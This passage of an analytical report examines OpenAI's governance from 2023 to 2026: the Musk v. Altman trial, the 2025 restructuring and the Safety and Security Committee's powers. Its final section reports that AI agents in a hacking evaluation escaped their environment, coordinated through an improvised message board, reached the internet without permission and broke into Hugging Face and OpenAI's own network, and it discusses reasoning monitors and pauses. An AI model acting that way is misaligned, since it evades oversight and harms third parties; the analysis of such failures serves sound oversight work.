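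Musk's lawyers argued that the messages showed Microsoft influencing a charity's board even though it had no seat there. Nadella answered that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored them (GeekWire). Musk's lawyers also quoted Nadella's 2023 remark that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them", which he said was about the technology (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*).

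Microsoft couldn't appoint anyone to OpenAI's board, and Summers joined it despite Smith's objection. But Altman went beyond asking for advice when he described the proposed board to the Microsoft executives and asked whether they could "live with it", presumably because he needed their support. Nadella admitted that he had opposed Greene and Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. That is a sensible concern for an investor, but a poor reason for a charity to reject a director. The messages can't show whether either would have been appointed without his objection.

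Microsoft had other ways to influence OpenAI. It already had a contractual veto over some major corporate changes. After the crisis, it gained a non-voting observer on the board, a position it gave up in July 2024.

None of the people the Microsoft executives suggested as directors had a safety background. When Musk's lawyer asked why, Nadella said he hadn't thought safety was the problem. He wanted directors with enough "maturity" to make sure OpenAI didn't "blow up". This is understandable given what he had just watched, but two of the departing directors, Toner and McCauley, had been among the board's main critics of how Altman handled safety reviews. Campbell testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

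### The first reforms

As part of the deal, Taylor and Summers oversaw an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence. But Altman had helped choose them to supervise the investigation of his own dismissal, and they were deciding whether he should keep his job just after most of the staff had threatened to resign over his removal. Smith was worried enough about Summers to warn Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry".

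OpenAI announced the results of WilmerHale's review in March 2024. The law firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It ruled out product safety, the pace of OpenAI's work, and the company's finances as causes of the removal. OpenAI published a summary but not the full report, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers handled the conflicting accounts of GPT-4 Turbo.

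The board then reappointed Altman as a director and added Desmond-Hellmann, former Sony executive Nicole Seligman, and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. It also adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

These are much the same remedies that companies adopt after an accounting scandal. Some did fit the crisis. A hotline might have brought complaints about Altman to the board without secret memos, and new directors with experience of large companies were less likely to mishandle a dismissal. But until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. That threat limited what a new hotline could achieve. OpenAI dropped the provision after it became public.

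On 28 May 2024, the board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and gave it 90 days to review OpenAI's safety practices. Its members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman, the chief executive. A committee that included Altman could hardly act as an independent check on him, but it may have been a reasonable way to gather recommendations, since he would have to carry them out.

In September the board turned the SSC into an independent oversight committee. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies AI safety, became the chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, was the fourth member. The committee would receive briefings on major models and could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its safety concerns.

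The SSC was the most substantial of the 2024 reforms. The old directors could fire Altman, but they had no routine opportunity to examine a new model and ask for more time. The SSC gave a few directors that opportunity, which was far less drastic than dismissing him. Kolter's appointment also partly addressed Campbell's complaint about expertise.

### The safety teams that OpenAI lost

While the board was adding oversight, OpenAI was losing many of the people who studied the longer-term dangers of AI. In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left the company in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded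 the team and moved its remaining members to other teams.

The AGI Readiness team, where Campbell worked, studied how OpenAI and the world should prepare for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI dissolved the team in October 2024. Campbell testified that about half of her team left the company and that OpenAI's mission would be hard to achieve without this kind of work. The Superalignment team had ended months earlier, although press accounts of her testimony place the end of both teams in late 2024.

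OpenAI continued to work on safety. Kolter testified that about 200 people there worked on it in 2026, including by training models to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring their use. He also said that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety. His testimony and Campbell's are compatible if OpenAI was spending more on safeguards for current products and less on problems that might arise later. A committee that reviews one release at a time would be much more likely to notice missing safeguards than a lack of work on later problems.

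Staff cuts like these don't prove that the crisis weakened safety. Sutskever testified that he left because he had a new idea that suited a new company, and OpenAI was already becoming more commercial before the board fired Altman. But the crisis probably made it harder for employees with similar concerns to trust the board to support them against management.

### The verdict, and what the court didn't decide

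On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's claims after less than two hours of deliberation. It unanimously found that he had sued too late (Michigan Public, 2026). The nine jurors had only an advisory role, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with them and dismissed the claims. Musk said he would appeal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult, because whether he had sued too late was a question of fact and the jury had plenty of evidence for its finding.

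In American law, a *statute of limitations* sets a deadline for bringing a claim. According to Devtake, the cut-off dates for the three claims in this case were 5 August 2021, 14 November 2021 and 5 August 2022. All three dates are more than a year before Altman was fired, so the jury could reach its verdict without deciding whether the old board was right to dismiss him, whether he had misled anyone about a safety review, or whether Microsoft had too much influence over the new board.

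The jury also never decided whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable duties, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Even a win for Musk might have revealed little about OpenAI's safety checks. The judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. She also limited evidence about the 2025 restructuring, which came after Musk sued.

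The trial provided testimony under oath and messages written before anyone knew how the crisis would end. These are better evidence than anonymous quotations in the press, but each side chose the exhibits that helped its case. GeekWire notes that its first account relied on a partial record that Musk's side had selected. OpenAI's lawyers questioned Sutskever at length about his failure to verify the memo. Neither side had much reason to produce evidence of an ordinary safety review that went well.

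Some of the most important conversations left no written record. Nadella repeatedly asked for phone calls in his messages, including one to Summers about the new board. Witnesses were recalling events from about two years earlier, and some had money at stake. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. That might have made his testimony more favorable to OpenAI, although much of it was damaging to Altman.

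### Were the checks stronger by the end of 2024?

| Criterion | Before the crisis | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Directors could dismiss the chief executive but did not routinely review releases | The SSC could delay a release |
| Independence | Three of the six directors were OpenAI executives | Altman was the only executive on the board and was not on the SSC |
| Information | Directors learned of ChatGPT from Twitter | The SSC received briefings, and staff had a hotline |
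| Resources | Superalignment had a promise of computing power | An AI safety expert chaired the SSC, but two specialist teams had gone |
| Durability | Most of the directors who used their power lost their seats within days | The board could change the SSC by another vote |
| Use when it was needed | Directors acted against Altman but stopped no release | The SSC reviewed a model named o1, and OpenAI announced no delays |

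The new arrangement was probably better than the old one on authority over releases and on information. But the directors had known so little before that even poor information could have been an improvement, and the SSC's briefings came from the managers it was supposed to check.

The effect on the board's independence is harder to judge. Removing Altman from the SSC clearly improved the committee, but the original board had included three people who had no obligation to him and were willing to fire him. Their successors joined a board whose first members Altman had helped choose. They may be just as willing to oppose him, but this had not been publicly tested by the end of 2024.

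Research on future systems probably lost resources, while board-level review of current systems probably gained them. As for whether that review was used, Kolter later testified about delayed releases, but in 2024 outsiders could see no case of the Safety and Security Committee disagreeing with management.

The board kept its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, but that power probably became weaker in practice. Any later director considering a dismissal would know that the staff might leave, that a partner might hire them, and that the directors might lose their own jobs instead. More experienced directors might manage a dismissal better, with a proper investigation and a public explanation, but Altman also knew that the last attempt had ended in his reinstatement.

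The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would be most useful in a dispute with Altman over a valuable release. In 2024 its independence depended on the board, which had taken him off the committee and could have put him back just as easily.

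## OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, clause by clause

At the end of 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit board could have abolished the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) with a single vote. OpenAI then proposed, and later abandoned, a plan that would have left the nonprofit no say over releases. By October 2025, OpenAI had signed an agreement with California that included the committee's power to halt a release.

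### From the December plan to the October deal

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It created a for-profit company in 2019 because it expected to need about $10 billion and couldn't raise that in donations. The nonprofit fully controlled the company through a management entity that it owned. Investors' returns were capped, and the nonprofit would receive anything above the cap. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* puts the cap at 100 times the original stake. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, doubted in a 2019 email that the cap was "terribly constraining", according to GeekWire.

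On 27 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control" the business. The nonprofit would own some shares and hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care and education. The announcement gave the nonprofit no role in safety. OpenAI said investors wanted to back it but, at the scale it now needed, expected ordinary shares. It also said the existing structure didn't let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance its mission.

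Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit would leave the public benefit corporation free to become a "normal company" (The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024)). In April 2025, a group of lawyers, AI experts and former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. Their letter, Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), quoted Altman's May 2023 testimony to the US Senate that nonprofit control, capped profits and the nonprofit's right to govern artificial general intelligence helped keep OpenAI focused on its mission. The group asked why these safeguards had become obstacles a year later.

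On 5 May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the new PBC. The plan would still remove the cap on profits. PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge* reports that Bret Taylor, the board's chair, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure.

In a second letter, Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that a PBC's directors must by default balance the mission against shareholders' financial interests, no matter who appoints them. If the nonprofit fired a director for putting profit first, the replacement would have the same duty and might make the same decision. The old company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. To preserve that priority, the attorneys general had to change the directors' duties as well as decide who could appoint them.

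### Who could block the deal

Microsoft had the oldest veto. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, "Major Decisions", such as a merger or a change in the company's structure, needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85%, so it could block any of these decisions alone. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that its veto covered the conversion to a public benefit corporation (PBC).

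Newer investors had tied the terms of their funding to the restructuring. According to Ebrahim (2026), a $6.6 billion funding round in late 2024 would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional for-profit. A later financing led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring by the end of 2025. These investors couldn't force the conversion, but they could make failing to convert very expensive for OpenAI.

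The attorneys general could go to court to protect the nonprofit's charitable purpose and assets. They may not have needed to win, because a lawsuit that lasted into 2026 would have missed SoftBank's deadline. Delaware opened its review on 9 October 2024, when news of the conversion emerged, and hired its own financial adviser, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

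Everyone with this kind of leverage got something. Microsoft and OpenAI first had to agree on what OpenAI was worth, which Microsoft's bankers put at $122 billion to $177 billion and OpenAI's bankers put at $353 billion. In September 2025 the two companies settled on a 32.5% stake for Microsoft, which new investment had diluted to 27% by the time the deal closed on 28 October. OpenAI also promised to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services and extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts. Other investors got shares with no cap on their returns, and the attorneys general got 20 concessions.

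The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares this with the stake of about $30 billion reportedly under discussion that January. But the Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above the cap. Outsiders can't tell whether the exchange was fair, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how the caps changed.

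The Foundation's share has probably shrunk since then. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain calculates that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation now owns 22.3%, worth about $190 billion.

### The old, proposed and final structures

| | Before the 2023 crisis | December 2024 proposal | Final structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to remove directors | Members of the nonprofit's board could remove one another | Shareholders, with the nonprofit in a minority | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders within limits |
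| Limit on investor returns | Capped, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Ordinary shares, with no mention of a cap | No cap |
| Duty in safety decisions | Mission before profit, as in all decisions | Balance the mission against other interests | Mission only |
| Power to halt a release | The nonprofit's board | The company alone | The company or the SSC |
| Who declares that AGI has been reached | The nonprofit's board | Not specified | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees |
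| Investor vetoes | Microsoft could block "Major Decisions" | Not specified | None in the California memorandum |
| Board overlap | One board governed both organisations | Not specified | All Foundation directors except one, and later two, also sit on the company's board |
| Outside enforcement | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit's full control | Shareholders, with attorneys general overseeing only the nonprofit | Attorneys general, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the written conditions, as well as large shareholders |

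The AGI clause changed more because of Microsoft than because of the attorneys general. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have lost access to later models if OpenAI's board declared that it had reached AGI. Fortune (2024) expected the December plan to change this exception. Under the final deal, Microsoft keeps its rights through 2032 even if OpenAI builds AGI.

Under the old rule, OpenAI's board could have kept AGI from Microsoft if it considered the technology too dangerous to sell. The SSC can still halt OpenAI's own releases, but it's unclear how far it could restrain a partner that already has the technology. Microsoft has reportedly bypassed a safety check before, testing GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without approval from the safety panel it ran jointly with OpenAI. But the old rule also let OpenAI decide when Microsoft's rights ended, and having a panel check that decision is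 a reasonable remedy.

### How the nonprofit keeps control

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) has 28 numbered paragraphs. Delaware's conditions are much the same, but its attorney general set them out in a "Statement of No Objection" rather than an agreement signed by both sides.

Under paragraph 2, the nonprofit Foundation controls the company as long as it holds *Class N* shares, which give the Foundation's board the "sole power" to appoint the company's directors. These shares are separate from the Foundation's 26% stake, so that stake can shrink without the Foundation losing the right to choose the directors.

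The wording on removing directors is weaker. The Foundation has "the power" to remove them, but not the sole power. Under the company's charter, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove directors, although shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. At closing, those other shareholders held 74%, so they could reach two-thirds on their own if about nine-tenths of their shares voted together.

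Investors could use this vote to punish a director who had blocked a release. But the Foundation would choose the replacement, and a director who lost a seat on the company's board could stay on the SSC, which belongs to the Foundation.

Paragraph 2 also lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares, so the board could surrender control of appointments even though investors can't take it away.

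Paragraph 7 lists what the company can't do without the nonprofit's written approval:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the article of its charter that states its mission
- agree to sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that can vote in the election of directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares

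The second item also protects the directors' special duty in safety decisions, which is in the same article as the mission statement. The list doesn't include choosing the chief executive, setting the research budget or signing a large commercial contract. If the Foundation dislikes one of these decisions and it doesn't count as a safety matter, the Foundation's main remedy is to replace the directors.

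Paragraph 19 requires the nonprofit to give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that materially reduces the Class N rights, or the relocation of either headquarters outside California. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but not the power to veto the change. The nonprofit must pay for any experts hired to review the proposal. Giving up the Class N shares isn't listed by name, though it would presumably count as a change of control.

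### What directors and the SSC can do about safety

Paragraph 8, the most unusual part of the deal, requires the company's directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", so they cannot weigh stockholders' financial interests. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation are allowed to put safety ahead of profit, but they are not required to ignore profit.

Suppose a new model would earn $5 billion in its first year, but tests suggest it could help criminals break into hospital networks. Unlike the directors of an ordinary PBC, OpenAI's directors can't weigh the $5 billion against the danger. They can still ask whether releasing the model would serve the mission, and OpenAI has long argued that commercial success does. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) told California's attorney general that if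 OpenAI couldn't compete with better-funded companies, "its ability to ensure beneficial AGI will be compromised". A director who wanted to release the risky model could make the same argument without mentioning stockholders.

Under paragraph 9, the SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit, and a contract must give it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This wording suggests that the company needs the committee's consent, so the committee can delay a release just by not approving it. But the right must also be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, and outsiders don't know what that was. If the committee was normally briefed and then allowed to object, the right may only entitle it to a briefing and a chance to object.

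Paragraph 11 is clearer. It lets the SSC require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The company therefore can't overrule the committee by showing that the model passed its tests.

The paragraph doesn't mention training or the use of models inside the company. The SSC reviews safety practices in both development and deployment, so it might be able to order a pause in training as a safety measure, but this is unclear from the memorandum.

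These provisions make the SSC more durable than it was in 2024. The nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the memorandum alone. But a future attorney general could agree to relax it, so the committee's protection depends partly on who wins that office.

### Who sits on the committee and what they learn

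Paragraph 10 bars the SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, from serving on the company's board. He can attend all of its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they're given about safety and security. But if managers keep something from the company's board, as they did with the launch of ChatGPT, paragraph 10 doesn't entitle Kolter to see it.

The rule applies only to the chair. When the deal closed, the SSC's other three members served on both boards. Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year, at least one more of the Foundation's current directors serve only on the Foundation's board. Even then, a large majority of the Foundation's directors would also sit on the board of the company they oversee.

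OpenAI says this overlap is meant to avoid "fragmented governance". The concern is reasonable, since outside directors tend to do badly when they can't easily learn about a business, and a separate Foundation board might know much less about OpenAI's models. The directors' two roles also conflict less over safety than over other matters, because under paragraph 8 they must consider only the mission when they make safety decisions for the company.

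The overlap is more damaging when the Foundation has to judge the company's directors, because most of the Foundation's board members would be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. Not For Private Gain argues that if these members are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's control would chiefly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. It cites a Financial Times report from February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk. So management may have had its own reasons to like a safeguard that critics wanted for safety.

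Paragraph 13 covers the committee's resources. The company must give the nonprofit, without charge, the staff, research access and technology it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board has the final say if the two disagree. This entitlement is strong, but it only helps if the nonprofit uses it. Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, warned in 80,000 Hours' podcast *OpenAI*, recorded a week after the deal, that leaving the work to four volunteer directors without staff would be a major failure.

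Under paragraph 17, the company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires. But the paragraph doesn't specify what the report must cover, so the company could probably comply without disclosing whether the SSC had delayed anything.

### What remains unpublished

Several documents that determine how much power the SSC really has were still not public in September 2026:

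- *The written consent of 15 September 2024*, in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority.
- *The contract between the nonprofit and the company* that is supposed to give the committee its approval right. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy.
- *The Support and Services Agreement*, which covers the staff and resources that the nonprofit can demand.

OpenAI also hasn't published the full terms of the Foundation's *warrant*, a right to receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Based on the valuation at closing, such a rise would make the company worth more than $5 trillion, not counting any new shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. The Foundation's 26% stake gives it a similar incentive.

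The phrase "safety and security" has no published definition either, although both the directors' special duty and the SSC's approval right depend on it. Paragraph 8 treats everything that SSC members do in that role as a safety and security issue, which is rather circular because the committee's role is to deal with safety and security issues.

A bold SSC could use this to claim wide powers, but the company could also treat a decision as purely commercial and never bring it to the SSC. Such decisions might include lobbying against a safety law or closing a research team, as OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in 2024. Without the contract or a definition, outsiders can't tell whether the SSC would have a say in either.

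### Did "safely" leave the mission statement?

In early 2026, Ebrahim and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission. Their evidence was that the short mission summary in the nonprofit's tax filings no longer includes the word. Ebrahim took this as a sign that profits now mattered more to OpenAI than safety. The legal texts are a better guide to what OpenAI has to do.

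| Text | Wording |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit's 2020 certificate of incorporation | Its purpose is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and it "may also" support efforts to "safely develop and distribute" the technology |
| The old company's operating agreement, as OpenAI quoted it in 2023 | The mission is "ensuring that safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity" |
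| The California memorandum, 2025 | The nonprofit's mission remains as it is in its certificate, and the company's mission is identical |

The restructuring left the word "safely" in the nonprofit's legal purposes, in a sentence of the certificate about what the nonprofit may do. The main statement of purpose already lacked the word in 2020, three years before the crisis.

More importantly, the new charter puts the mission ahead of profit only on safety and security issues. The old operating agreement gave the mission priority over profit in everything the company did. On other issues, directors can now balance the mission against other interests.

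### Arguments for and against the deal

Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry" and argued that the nonprofit would now have major resources before AGI arrives, rather than having to wait for profits above a distant cap. OpenAI had argued more broadly, in its letter to California, that if it fell behind for lack of money, companies with no charitable mission would control the technology. This argument depends on the claim that OpenAI would behave better than its competitors.

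Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, defended the deal mainly on grounds of safety and control. The nonprofit kept the right to choose the company's directors, the company did not gain control of the SSC, and the mission took priority in safety decisions. She presented these as gains over OpenAI's first proposal, which would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

Not For Private Gain agrees that the final version is "a substantial improvement" on that proposal, but considers it significantly worse than the original structure. The old nonprofit board could have told the company to raise its prices, turn down a partner or slow its research for any reason that served the mission. The Foundation can now veto a short list of corporate changes, choose directors, and intervene directly on safety. It has also lost the exclusive right to govern AGI, which Whitmer called a "poignant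 loss".

Outside enforcement may have improved in practice, even though its legal scope is narrower. The attorneys general used to have authority over everything the nonprofit controlled, but no regular schedule for using it. Now members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter. It should also be easier to prove that OpenAI broke a specific promise than to prove that its directors neglected a general duty to humanity.

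The final structure is probably better than the one before the crisis for decisions about a particular release, because the old board had no routine way to examine a model. But the nonprofit's position looks weaker on decisions that affect safety less directly, such as how fast to build new models and how much to spend on research into their dangers.

### How far did the 2023 crisis cause it?

OpenAI says it restructured because it needed money. In its letter to California, it pointed out that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025, and that Musk's company xAI had raised more than $12 billion. Many potential investors had declined to invest because of OpenAI's structure, and those who did invest had demanded changes. OpenAI discusses the 2023 crisis separately in the letter, as a reason the board had become stronger.

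This account has good support. OpenAI also changed its structure in 2019 to raise money, when there was no leadership crisis. By 2025 Altman was writing that OpenAI needed hundreds of billions of dollars. The new investors got their terms while OpenAI was growing fast, which fits the general pattern in which investors gain power as a company raises more money and doesn't look much like a rescue after a disaster.

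But the need for money doesn't explain every part of the December plan. After OpenAI agreed in May to leave the nonprofit in control, SoftBank reaffirmed its commitment to invest up to $30 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures as public benefit corporation under non-profit control* (2025). So investors seem to have needed ordinary shares and uncapped returns, but not the end of nonprofit control, though they may have accepted that control only because the attorneys general left them little choice.

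The crisis could help explain why OpenAI tried to end nonprofit control anyway. In November 2023, investors learned that a board with no duty to them could fire the chief executive and put their money at risk over a weekend. The crisis also changed who made the decision. OpenAI's letter of May 2025 dates the board's discussions to "the past year", so they began after most of the directors who had fired Altman had left. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley might well have resisted a plan to end nonprofit control. There is no direct evidence that anyone designed the plan to prevent another firing, though, and it may have been just an ambitious opening offer.

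OpenAI would therefore probably have converted to uncapped shares without the crisis, but money alone is a weaker explanation for its attempt to end nonprofit control. The crisis also made the final deal better for safety. OpenAI created the SSC during the reforms that followed Altman's return, and the attorneys general built their main safety conditions around it. Without the crisis, they might have had no such committee to protect.

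## How OpenAI's safety checks worked in 2026

On 12 May 2026 Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models" twice, according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026). He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that there had been no pushback.

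This testimony counts against the view that the SSC is purely symbolic, because a symbolic committee would probably not have delayed anything. If the committee's questions held up launches, the company was presumably waiting for its decision, which suggests that a release needs the committee's consent. The restructuring documents left this unclear.

The public still doesn't know which models the SSC delayed, for how long or why. Both delays could have happened before the October 2025 memorandum, because the SSC had been an oversight committee since September 2024. Delaying a flagship model by a month might lose OpenAI customers, but a week's delay to a minor one would do little harm. The lack of pushback could mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has never asked for anything that would hurt the business much.

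In an interview published by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's work covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from catastrophic risks to the everyday problems of widely used AI.

### Who knew what in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and took credentials and some private data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network.

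OpenAI later published a timeline in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and journalists and critics took more dates from its technical report.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
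| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after the agents crash an internal service |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its height |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a worried customer |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

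The decision on 27 June is the clearest missed chance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders had traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board to move through the network. The people on call didn't know what was coming and shouldn't be judged too harshly. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July didn't know about the message board, although a team in the same company had seen an agent using it in May. Boeing's safety system had a similar weakness, because managers did not consistently pass on employees' reports.

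OpenAI also had automatic monitors that might have caught the agents. These monitors read the reasoning that models write out as they work. OpenAI ran them on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover OpenAI's own part in the attack internally, but only after Hugging Face had announced the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts the delay at a week.

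### Did anyone tell the committee?

As of September 2026, it was not public whether anyone had told the SSC, before the attack on Hugging Face, about the sightings in May, the alert in June or the outage in July. OpenAI's August account also doesn't identify who approved the restart on 7 July. In it, OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, which suggests that the old rules were vague.

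The SSC's role after the discovery is better documented. OpenAI said in July that the committee was overseeing its review and receiving regular briefings on the new security controls. This is a guess, but if the leaders handling the outage had not heard about the earlier warnings, the committee probably hadn't either.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to examine the incident. It gave them unusually generous access, including about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and thought. But OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July, so it did not cover June, when staff had let the evaluation continue. The review also examined the agents' behaviour rather than the managers'. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of how its staff handled most of the warnings.

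The SSC's clearest power, halting a release, was of little use here because the main cause was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It is unclear whether the committee can stop an internal test.

Part-time directors should not be expected to respond to an alert on a Saturday in June, but they could have asked months earlier which tests ran without monitoring and what would happen if a model escaped from one. A committee with its own technical staff would have been more likely to ask.

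### The slowdown and the pauses

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then let work resume gradually. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company also paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

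OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it put its largest planned run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research jobs were still waiting for better security. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain.

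The slowdown had two causes, Hugging Face and Astra, and it is hard to say how much effect either would have had alone. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the Critical threshold, so some of what OpenAI did in August brought it into line with its own policy.

A new rule shifts the burden of proof from stopping an activity to continuing it. The monitors page the safety, security and research teams about the most serious alerts. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June the evaluation continued because on-call staff saw no need to stop it. NASA's managers made the same mistake with Columbia when they asked engineers to prove that the wing was unsafe.

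On 20 September OpenAI paused again, after a research model gained limited internet access. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause is the best sign that OpenAI's behaviour had changed, because in the spring work had continued for weeks after agents reached the internet. The model's access is also a sign that the August controls had not kept every model contained.

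OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI has also introduced *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next use. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

The review before staff use addresses the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed, since a model can do damage without being released to the public. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes an early version of this review for Astra. Before wider internal use, Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It is unclear whether the SSC has a vote in any of these reviews.

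### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021, joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. He does not sit on the company's board, and he joined Kolter as one of two specialists on the committee.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three years, figures he described as rough statements of belief. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices in particular.

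Christiano also wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC is hard to judge by that standard. Its two formal delays became public through Kolter's testimony in a lawsuit about something else.

### Which steps were binding?

| Step | Who decided | What holds OpenAI to it |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays before May 2026 | The SSC asked for them | The memorandum now protects the SSC's power over releases |
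| August slowdown | The company, by its own account | Its Preparedness Framework, which it can amend |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | Not established | Not established |
| 30-minute rule | The company | Company policy |
| Safety cases and new reviews | The company, with the SSC's part unclear | Company policy |
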